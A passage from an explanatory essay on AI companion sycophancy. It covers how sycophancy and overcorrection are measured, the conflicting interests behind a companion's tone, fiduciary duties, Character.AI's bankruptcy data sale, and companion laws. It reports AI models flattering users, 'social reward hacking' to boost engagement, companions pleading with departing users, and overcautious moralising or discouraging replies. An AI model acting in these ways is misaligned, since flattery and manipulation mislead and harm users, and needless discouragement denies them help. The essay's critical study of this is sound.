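Users can try this themselves. The person who is quitting could ask, "Is it a good idea to quit a job without a plan?", which invites reasons on both sides, whereas "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" invites support. But the question leaves out that the person has already decided and may be upset. The experiment's instruction made this loss likely because it asked for a question without pronouns. The researchers warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning and make replies less empathetic, and they suggest turning it off where people want reassurance.

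The experiment also tests agreement more clearly than it tests good advice. A question states no view for the model to agree with, so some of the difference between questions and statements is almost built into the scoring. All the prompts were single messages written by an AI. Rewriting might help much less when a user keeps arguing for ten turns, because the model would still have the earlier turns in its context.

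### Are newer models less sycophantic?

In October 2026, technology sites reported that OpenAI was making ChatGPT more willing to contradict users. One of these reports was PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article based on a Digital Trends story, but its figures are for GPT-5, a model from 2025. In targeted tests, 14.5 percent of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with under 6 percent of GPT-5's. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances.

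These are large improvements, and measuring sycophancy at all is progress since the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched without a test for it. But without the starting rate, a 69 percent fall doesn't show how common sycophancy still is.

In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that people found recent versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but that Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic. Users would find subtler agreement hard to notice, as people in Cheng's live-chat experiment did.

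The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is more informative about calibration because it covers two opposite faults. Anthropic found that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone, had slightly increased. The training that reduced sycophancy may have caused some of this increase, although the two could also have changed for separate reasons.

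Reducing one fault doesn't have to make the other worse. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needlessly judgmental caveats. This shows that a developer can reduce two opposite kinds of mistake at once, but the result is about safety rules, so it doesn't show that Astra disagrees with users at the right times. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though its results on safety, including user wellbeing, were mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

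### When a model disagrees too much

A companion that challenges people too readily can contradict someone who is right or be cold to someone who needs comfort. If a person writes, "My mother died on Monday and I should have visited more," a careful assessment of whether they visited enough would be cruel, even if it was accurate.

A fall in sycophancy can hide the first kind of mistake. Suppose 100 people ask about a decision, and 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A company retrains its companion and halves its rate of sycophancy.

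| | Agrees with someone who is wrong | Challenges someone who is right | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 23 |
| After, if it distinguishes people better | 10 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 13 |
| After, if it just challenges more people | 10 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 25 |

The sycophancy score is the same in the last two rows, but in the last row the companion makes more mistakes than it did before. Wrongly talking someone out of a good job offer does more harm than praising a mediocre poem. A company would have to weigh both columns, which it can't do if it measures only the first. Anthropic's study gives a rate for sycophancy but no matching rate for unwarranted challenge. Its text-message example suggests that Opus 4.7 had become better at distinguishing cases, but one conversation is weak evidence.

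Some tests reward disagreement whether or not the user deserves it. The graders in *Ask Don't Tell* marked models down for avoiding disagreement on questions where reasonable people differ, so a model could improve its score by objecting to a sensible view. Vennemeyer and colleagues' praise formula, which doesn't account for too little praise, has a similar flaw, as do the measures that penalised the more courteous comments in Isley and colleagues' study.

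A model that never changed its answers would also pass a popular test of whether models give in to pressure. In TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent asks GPT-6 for the capital of Australia and, after it correctly says Canberra, pushes back three times with increasing frustration. To detect stubbornness, a tester also has to start with a wrong answer from the model and see whether it accepts a valid correction.

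Sargent's other test is better suited to quarrels. He tells the chatbot about the same made-up argument twice, once from each side. A sycophantic companion would side with whoever is telling the story, and an overcorrected one would side against them. A well-calibrated one would reach the same judgement both times, if the two versions contained the same facts. A companion that refused to judge either version would also pass, so the test can't show whether a companion's advice is useful.

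Other tests detect overcorrection directly. *FIGS* checks whether models withhold validation that users deserve, and *CompanionBench* penalises cold corrections. Anthropic's measure of wet-blanket replies detects a discouraging tone that a test of factual accuracy would miss. A developer who ran these alongside a sycophancy test could see whether retraining had made a model more discerning or only more negative.

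### What happens after the reply

All these tests score what the model wrote. Suppose a companion asks the person who is quitting, "What would you live on next month?" The person might wait and find a better job by spring, resign anyway and stop mentioning work to the companion, or spend another year in a job that is making them ill. The reply gets the same score in all three cases, so a low rate of sycophancy can't show that a companion challenged the right people.

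Anthropic accepts that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22 percent of cases, people mentioned other support, such as family, friends or professionals. The rest may have had nobody else to ask, or may have had someone and not mentioned it.

Missing information of this kind can make a good reply look better than it is. When someone asks about medication or immigration, Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends talking to a professional. This is the right advice for many people, but some users told Claude that they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The recommendation may be no help to them, and a sycophancy score would not reflect that because the recommendation isn't flattery.

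Better replies still might not improve people's lives, as Luettgau and colleagues' experiment with personal advice suggests. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews would show what people did, but not what they would have done after talking to a more agreeable model.

A company could answer that by randomly giving half of the people who ask for guidance the old model and half the retrained one, then asking everyone a month later what they decided, whether they regret it and how they are doing. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an effect of size d takes about 16/d² people in each group, so detecting even a very small effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in total. If a tenth of the people behind those 38,000 guidance conversations answered the questions, that would be enough.

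## Whose goals does a tuned tone serve?

Even with a trial of thousands of people, researchers can't determine which companion is better until someone decides what counts as better. They could ask people how they felt after the chat, ask a year later whether they regret their decision, or check whether they still pay for the app. These measures can favour different replies, and different parties care about different measures.

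### Who wants what from one reply

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that most ethical work on companions focuses on the user and the AI and treats the developer as secondary. But the developer chooses the companion's personality, memory and training, and can change them at any time. Lange draws on a scheme by Gabriel and Keeling with four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. One kind of failure in their scheme is an AI that advances the developer's interests at the user's expense.

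A companion's tone can affect more parties than these four. The table shows what some of them might want when a user writes, "I'm quitting my job tomorrow. I don't have a plan."

| Party | What they want | Reply they would probably like |
|---|---|---|
| The user tonight | To feel brave and understood | "It takes guts to walk away." |
| The user next spring | To have left without running out of money | "What would you live on next month?" |
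| The developer | A user who comes back, and no scandal | Anything warm that keeps the user's trust |
| A business that provides the companion, such as the user's employer | Fewer resignations | "Have you talked to your manager?" |
| An advertiser, such as a lender | A new customer | "A small loan could tide you over." |
| The user's partner | The rent paid, and a say in the decision | "What does your partner think?" |

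Everyone in the table could accept a warm tone, so their interests conflict mostly over stance. The question about next month's money serves the partner and the user's own interests next spring. It may also serve the developer, whose reputation suffers if its advice ruins people, and the employer, who would like the user to reconsider.

These interests diverge if the details change. If the user has a better job waiting, leaving is good for them, but the employer still wants them to stay. If the user has no savings, the lender gains from a resignation the user may regret. The partner's interests can also differ from the user's, since a partner may want the salary to continue even when the job is making the user ill.

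### Giving people the tone they ask for

The simplest policy is to give users the tone and stance they ask for. Adults normally decide for themselves whose advice to take and how blunt it should be, and they know far more about their lives than a software company does. There is also demand for affirmation. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher quoted in Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), is not surprised that people want flattery, or at least some psychological safety, when others are always ready to judge them online.

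Some people value a chatbot's validation even though they know it is sycophantic. TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* includes interviews with several of them, under changed names. Nadia had to revise for a master's exam three weeks after her father died, and found Claude offered the right mix of grief counselling and exam preparation. Luca, who felt undervalued at work, knew the chatbot was only confirming an existing opinion but still found it "oddly therapeutic". Claire considers ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust but enjoys its praise anyway. It is hard to argue that a company wrongs these people by giving them what they want.

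The main difficulty is that a product can shape the preferences it then satisfies. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues note in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that developers usually treat a person's preferences as fixed before that person starts using an AI. A companion that someone talks to for months may change both what they want and how they judge what they get. In the worst case, which the paper calls "social reward hacking", an AI uses social cues to shape someone's preferences in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the company nor the user intends it.

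Someone who used to like blunt advice may find it cold after a year of affirmation. If the company then asks which tone they prefer and supplies affirmation, it is following a preference it helped create. But this can't fully explain why people like agreement, because in the experiment where 54.6 percent of people chose the sycophantic AI, they had talked to it for only three turns.

A defender of expressed preferences can also reply that friends, families and advertisements shape everyone's tastes, so counting only uninfluenced preferences would rule out all of them. A better test is whether someone would stand by a preference after learning how they came to have it.

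Abbey, another of TechRadar's interviewees, had been using ChatGPT to complain about a difficult manager. One day she pasted in a conversation, and the chatbot validated her manager's side instead of hers. She concluded that it would agree with her even if she was behaving badly. Everyone in the article who had relied heavily on a chatbot in a difficult period eventually found its validation artificial or hollow. Luca turned down the personality settings but still called it "a decent enough proxy" for the validation that people need. These are a few people who agreed to talk to a journalist, so their stories don't show how many users never come to doubt a chatbot's validation.

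### Serving the goals people have on reflection

A company could instead serve people's considered goals. The person who is quitting, for example, said in March that they wanted to save six months' rent. Kirk and colleagues describe choosing between such goals and immediate wishes as a conflict between a person's present and future selves. Immediate help is pleasant, but too much of it may leave people less able to manage without it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI could sometimes make its help slightly harder to get, or use evidence to persuade people to change a habit if they want that. For example, a companion might ask the user to draft a budget before offering its own.

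This policy depends on who identifies the goals. The user can state them, or the company can infer them from behaviour or assume them from a general idea of what is good for people. The less the company relies on the user's own words, the more easily it can find goals that suit its business. A company that profits from long conversations could easily decide that its users most want connection.

Critics may also call the policy paternalism, overriding someone's choice for their own good. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers a user who asks for tips on the best vape. A companion concerned only with the user's health would refuse. Erickson thinks a companion could answer and warn of the risks, because its role is to advise and not to act as a moral authority. Refusal is easier to justify when the harm is severe, immediate or likely to fall on other people, but Erickson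 admits the line is hard to draw.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge, in *On Liberty* (1859), helps separate advice from interference. If there is no time to warn a man about to step onto the bridge, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. The companion's question "What would you live on next month?" is a warning of this kind, and it leaves the user free to resign. The charge of paternalism would be much stronger if the companion refused to help with the resignation letter, or brought up money every evening until the user gave in.

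A harder problem is that a companion can also influence what people want on reflection. Kirk and colleagues ask how people can make choices that are really their own while an AI keeps shaping their preferences. Someone who has discussed their plans with a companion for a year may sincerely endorse goals that it suggested. Asking them to think again won't reveal the companion's influence, especially if they think it over with the same companion.

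A company can reduce this problem without solving it. It can record goals in the user's own words before the companion comments on them, let the user edit or delete them, and ask every few months whether they still apply. If the person who is quitting has never mentioned savings, the companion can ask what they want from the next six months instead of guessing.

### Looking at the rest of someone's life

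A companion could follow someone's requests and stated goals and still leave them worse off. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose a broader standard called socioaffective alignment, which means fitting an AI to human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other over time. They base it on three psychological needs: competence (being able to do things and change one's situation), autonomy (making one's own choices), and relatedness (feeling that one belongs).

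The strongest argument for this standard is that some effects appear only over many conversations. A reviewer might approve every reply the companion gave about the job and miss that the user had stopped discussing work with their partner. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, people enjoyed their conversations with the sycophantic AI but ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

But a company that tries to look after someone's whole life has to know a lot about it and have a view of how it should go. Lange points out that to detect harms users can't see, a developer has to observe them more closely, which gives it more power over them. A person's needs can also conflict. A companion might ease a housebound person's loneliness while making them less inclined to phone their sister, and Kirk and colleagues don't offer a rule for deciding which effect matters more. Erickson notes that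 ideas of a good life also vary between cultures.

But the company can act on this standard without managing anyone's life. It can study users in large groups, for example by checking whether people see their friends less after six months with one version than with another, and change the product for everyone. Lange suggests that outside reviewers with no commercial ties to the company should check this monitoring and be free to publish what they find. Within a conversation, concern for someone's wider life might require only modest things, such as not discouraging them from talking to their partner.

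A sensible company could combine all three policies. It could set the tone according to users' requests, since users can easily notice a tone that doesn't suit them and it usually does little harm. It could use their written goals to help decide when to challenge them, and evidence about their wider lives to check whether the product is doing harm. The person who is quitting would then get the warmth they like, a question about the savings goal they set in March, and help with the letter if they still want to leave.

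### Letting users set the tone themselves

A company might try to avoid this question by letting each user choose. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the US and UK why they had customised a chatbot in some lasting way, for instance with standing instructions. Most of them used ChatGPT or another OpenAI service. The researchers sorted the written answers into themes and found that 83 percent customised it to get more useful help, 40 percent for emotional support or companionship, and 19 percent to get more pushback. Some of the last group wanted honest criticism of their ideas, and others wanted the AI to be hard on them when they didn't finish their tasks.

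The researchers urge caution with these percentages because they come from a qualitative study of people who had all customised a chatbot. The 19 percent is about 32 people. The team found its participants by screening 1,071 people who had used such systems, so only about 3 percent of those screened turned out to have customised a chatbot for more pushback. Others may want pushback too and ask for it in a single message.

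Some users who asked for less agreement didn't get it. One said that recent models were "awfully sycophantic" and tended to stay that way even when told to stop. The same user couldn't stop the chatbot from ending every paragraph with an offer to do something else. Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which people feel they are shaping an AI while its provider still controls important parts of its behaviour. The AI can also influence the settings meant to control it, since 41 percent of participants had involved it in customisation, for example by asking it to improve their instructions.

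Customising an AI can also make people trust it more without making it more reliable. Several participants felt more confident in its answers because they had set its tone or boundaries, but the researchers didn't test whether the answers had improved. The researchers also suspect that a user who asks only for a kinder tone may get an AI that agrees with them more, as happened with Ibrahim's warm models.

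In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants adjusted eight personality sliders, including "Decency" and "Subservience", while talking to a chatbot about a stressful deadline, a strange dream and a difficult team. For the team task, they imagined leading a group in which one member did little and another had strong, conflicting ideas. 58 percent settled on a polite, dependable helper, although the researchers thought the task called for a guide who would lead them to reflect. The researchers describe the helper's role as more like a servant's. One participant said that a harsher version had affected how they saw their team and their own ability to lead.

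Participants trusted this chatbot more after using it (3.85 out of 5) than they had trusted AI in general beforehand (3.57). But nobody used a version without sliders, so the sliders may not have caused the difference. A quarter of participants said that moving them had little effect.

Sliders serve what people want in the moment better than they serve considered goals. Someone who sets a coach to "blunt" on Sunday can switch it to "gentle" on Wednesday, just when the bluntness might have helped. A company could let people choose in advance to delay such changes until the next morning, with an exception for anyone in distress. The company would still be responsible for the default, because most companion users in the Elon survey hadn't customised their chatbot's personality.

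### What each way of making money rewards

A company's income gives it reasons to prefer some defaults to others. Suppose it can release a companion that wraps conversations up and sends each user about 300 replies a month, or one that keeps them going and sends 900. Each reply costs half a cent to produce. The numbers are invented:

| Who pays | Income per user per month | Profit from 300 replies | Profit from 900 replies |
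|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | $15 flat fee | $13.50 | $10.50 |
| Advertisers | 1 cent per reply | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| An employer or health service | $5 flat fee | $3.50 | $0.50 |

With a flat subscription, long conversations cost the company money, but it wants people to keep subscribing. The chattier version is more profitable overall only if people keep it at least 29 percent longer (13.50 / 10.50 ≈ 1.29), for instance 13 months instead of ten. A subscription business therefore has a reason to make users attached, even if it doesn't want them to have long conversations. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive suggesting that people naturally fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them. A company that sells extra messages to people who have used up their allowance has a reason to encourage both attachment and long conversations.

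Advertising directly rewards longer conversations, because each reply is another chance to show an advert. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and said that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. If it keeps to this, a lender's adverts won't affect the advice given to the person who is quitting. But OpenAI would still have an incentive to prolong conversations. Erickson warns that a chatbot could also favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge, and argues that a company funded by payday lenders should disclose that funding when someone asks about loans.

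When an employer or health service pays a flat fee per person, the companion's maker doesn't earn more from long conversations, but it has a reason to serve the buyer's goals. If a health service renews its contract when patients' depression eases, the maker has a good reason to help them. An employer that renews when fewer staff resign gives the maker a reason to have the companion talk people out of leaving, even when leaving would be good for them. Users may never learn which result the buyer is measuring.

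No business model removes sycophancy by itself. Lange notes that training on people's approval can produce it however the company earns its money, so even a charity's chatbot could flatter its users. A company that profits from engagement also has a reason not to correct it. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, because in their experiments the affirmation that distorted people's judgement also made them more willing to use the AI again. The incentive may be weaker when a chatbot is already agreeable.

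### When a companion changes or changes hands

A company can also change or withdraw a companion that people have grown fond of. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

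The protests are good evidence of what those users wanted, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was good for them. People can miss a companion whether it helped them or only flattered them. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar reaction among Replika users, some of whom reported heartbreak after the company changed its rules on sexual content. The researchers also point out that strong attachment can make an AI hard to switch off even if it never pleads to be left on.

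Lange doesn't think a company has to keep an old model forever. It should announce important changes in advance, explain them in terms that matter to users, allow a reasonable transition, and preserve people's conversation histories. It should also make sure the companion promises only what the company can deliver, so the companion shouldn't tell someone that it will always be there.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, raising the question of what happens to what people have confided when a company fails. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company was seeking to sell, license or dispose of all or nearly all of its assets. These included what users had told its characters.

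The first bidder for the app and its user data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that this was Octave Advisors, an investment firm.

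State officials had been trying for weeks to protect users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that Character.ai's standard sale contract left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. Rijo's later article, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), reports that the deal with Smirks and Pangs depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, and that privacy promises would end when the deal closed.

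The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia then opposed the sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. They also said Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

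Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Character.AI says that the accounts and data of people under 18 won't go to the buyer, which addresses one of the states' main objections. As of early December, the sale still needed the court's approval.

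Many people presumably confided in these characters because they seemed warm and discreet. A new owner can retune the characters to serve different goals from the original company's, and would already know a great deal about each user. Character.AI's chief executive says the new owner is committed to the platform's safety standards, and nothing suggests that it plans to exploit what it knows. But users who trusted the old company's promises could not ensure that its successor would keep them.

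### Should companions owe their users loyalty?

Doctors and lawyers also learn people's secrets and could profit from giving them bad advice. The law treats them as fiduciaries, who must act in the interests of the person who relies on them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the common law imposes a similar duty of loyalty on anyone acting as another person's agent, because an agent could otherwise exploit the position. Erickson notes that no such duty currently applies to conversational AI and argues that it should, with the companies legally responsible.

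Lange makes the most detailed case that developers of companions owe their users a fiduciary duty. The developer has a lot of control over things that affect a user's welfare, the user can't inspect or correct what the companion does, and the user comes to rely on it. These conditions aren't enough by themselves, because employers have great power over their staff without being fiduciaries. The duty arises when one party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest. In Lange's view, a company does this when it designs a companion to seem attentive and concerned, even if its terms of service deny any such promise. The duty would also cover a general assistant if someone used it for months and trusted it with personal information.

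A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange's example is a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under a conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, users wouldn't have to prove that a companion had made them lonelier. They would only have to show that the company had let its interest in engagement shape the replies at their expense.

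Lange applies this differently to three kinds of metric:

- Measures of whether users benefit create no conflict, so a company should train on them if it can.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to users' interests. Relying on them is a failure of competence at first, but becomes disloyal if the company knows that they mislead and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement.
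- Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a real conflict of interest.

A company has to eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it has to neutralise it, for instance by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that shapes replies, recording why it made each decision, and letting independent reviewers check its training. If it can do neither, it has to stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks neutralising a conflict is harder for AI than for financial advice, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a company that trains a model on engagement builds the conflict into the replies.

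The best-known objections come from the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who criticised an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users, that courts would struggle to enforce the duty for millions of people, and that a reassuring label could take the place of stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to AI that people use over long periods, applying it mainly through a company's internal organisation, and presenting it as an addition to regulation. This makes the proposal more practical but doesn't remove the conflict with shareholders.

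Another objection is that a companion is only a tool, like a hammer, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that hammers don't act as advisers, and that the duty would fall on the company anyway. Erickson also answers those who think the duty would be unworkable by saying that law firms and medical practices manage to meet theirs. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can take away a doctor's licence and a patient usually knows which doctor gave the advice, while a companion's reply comes from a model that many teams have shaped.

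A duty of loyalty also doesn't settle whether a companion should serve what someone wants now or what they will want months later. Its main value is in ruling out other people's goals. The companion couldn't choose its replies to help the employer reduce resignations, the lender gain a customer or the company collect another monthly fee. Lange argues that the duty should apply to whoever controls the system. That would include an employer that wrote the companion's instructions and, presumably, a company that bought Character.AI.

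### How to tell whose goals come first

Outsiders can't see a company's intentions, but they can look at what it does when usage and wellbeing conflict. A test of a new version can have four results:

| | Wellbeing rises | Wellbeing falls |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rises | Almost any company would launch it | Launching it puts usage first |
| Usage falls | Launching it puts wellbeing first | Hardly any company would launch it |

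Suppose a company tests 40 changes in a year, and usage and wellbeing move in opposite directions in ten of them. An auditor could judge the company's priorities by counting how often it chose wellbeing in those ten cases, since the other 30 didn't force a choice. If the company never accepted a fall in usage, it would struggle to claim that its users' welfare came first, especially since longer sessions can leave people worse off.

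It also matters which evidence can block a launch. OpenAI's expert testers evidently could not block the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A company could publish in advance which measures would block a launch and how far each would have to fall to do so. It could also disclose whether the people who set the companion's tone report to a manager whose bonus depends on retention.

A veto for wellbeing does little if the company measures wellbeing too roughly. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, a survey of 500 people per version can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. A change that lowered wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations would usually pass, because detecting it would take about 6,400 people per version. Usage logs can cover millions of people, so even a tiny rise in return visits is easy to see. A company with precise figures for usage and vague ones for wellbeing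 will tend to favour usage, even if everyone there wants to put wellbeing first. Lange's proposed duty of care would address this by requiring developers to look for harms they can detect. Under that duty, a company that could afford the larger survey but chose not to run it might already be in breach.

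## What do companies' own rules and the law require?

A company that measures users' wellbeing carefully can still ignore the results, though its own published rules or the law might stop it. Both now cover AI companions, but they focus on the worst failures, such as encouraging suicide, and rarely address companions that agree too much with their users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to help users and not to flatter them. The version of 27 October 2025 added an instruction to support people's ties to the wider world, even when someone treats the model as a companion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also rules out flattery, and tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest.

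The companies differ more in their reasons. OpenAI describes its assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and wants to give users as much autonomy as is safe. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue independently. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models, and users.

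Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term interests. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, if someone who asks for code doesn't want to learn programming, relying on Claude to write it is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping them find support elsewhere. This approach is close to serving people's considered goals and has the same weakness, which is that Claude has to guess what they would endorse.

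The two companies' rules may be closer in practice than their language suggests. OpenAI's instruction about outside ties already somewhat limits giving people whatever they ask for. Anthropic lets users ask Claude for harsh feedback, and lets them tell it to stop suggesting professional help if nothing indicates that they are at risk. Either company's model could reasonably give the person who is quitting a warm reply that includes a question about next month's rent and help with the letter.

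The rules also apply when another business supplies the companion. OpenAI lets developers override some of its defaults but not its highest-level rules. Anthropic lets a business restrict what Claude helps with, but not turn Claude against the people using it, for instance by having it create false urgency. An employer could probably tell Claude not to discuss resignations, but secretly telling it to frighten staff out of resigning would break Anthropic's rule.

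Models don't always follow companies' written rules. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was already public when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Anthropic concedes in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude's replies "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", and its own study found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations. Neither document gives the company's weights for different reward signals, so readers can't tell how much users' approval counts in training.

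Companies that specialise in AI companions publish less about this. Character.AI has safety pages and content rules, and in October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. But neither it nor Replika appears to have published a comparable standard for when a character should disagree with its user or let a conversation end.

### How far outsiders can check

OpenAI published its first detailed figures on emotional reliance in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It defines the problem as showing signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of one's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people.

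Automated graders judged 97 percent of an updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable in a set of deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 50 percent of the previous version's. Clinicians who read replies found 42 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics in the study, clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the 97 percent score depends heavily on whose judgement the grader follows.

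OpenAI said it would make emotional reliance a standard part of its safety tests, and the GPT-5.1 system card includes such a test. The results help people compare models if OpenAI keeps the test conversations and grading the same. Still, OpenAI defines emotional reliance, picks the conversations, runs the graders and decides what to publish. A low score for reliance also wouldn't show whether the model challenged people when it should have.

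Outsiders can test any model they can talk to. De Freitas and colleagues did this and found that companion apps sent pleading messages to users who said goodbye. But outsiders can't see the reward signals, the A/B tests or what happens to users over several months.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The order went to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, but not to the maker of Replika. The companies have to answer, but the inquiry doesn't require them to change their products.

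### Laws in force

California's companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition is based on what a chatbot can do, it may well include general assistants.

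Operators have to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a procedure to prevent replies that encourage suicide or self-harm and to refer people at risk to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they have to take steps against sexually explicit material. They also have to remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break.

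From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year on their suicide procedures to a state office, which will publish data from the reports, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots*. People injured by a violation can also sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out this right to sue because it could lead to large claims.

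An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026) bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It also requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

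The definition in New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Two of the features that can make a companion hard to leave are therefore part of the law's definition, but the law doesn't restrict either one. New York has since added an article on unsafe companion features for minors. It is listed in New York State Senate's *General Business Law*, the official index, though an article can be listed there before it takes effect.

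China's measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover services that simulate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Duball adds in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures limit model behaviour and make providers liable if they don't comply.

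The draft rules that Chinese regulators published in December 2025 would have barred providers of AI companions from making addiction, control of users' psychology or the replacement of social life a design goal. They would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The draft shows that a regulator is willing to write rules about a companion's purpose as well as its replies.

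The European Union had no law specifically about AI companions as of May 2026, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service. Its general AI law, the AI Act, has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

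Significant harm is a high threshold for a companion. A teaser that briefly delays someone's goodbye would hardly meet it, even if millions of people heard one every night. A companion that drove a user to a breakdown might meet it, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was likely to cause the breakdown. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls the Act's safeguards "feeble" in a chapter heading of its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

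### Two European proposals

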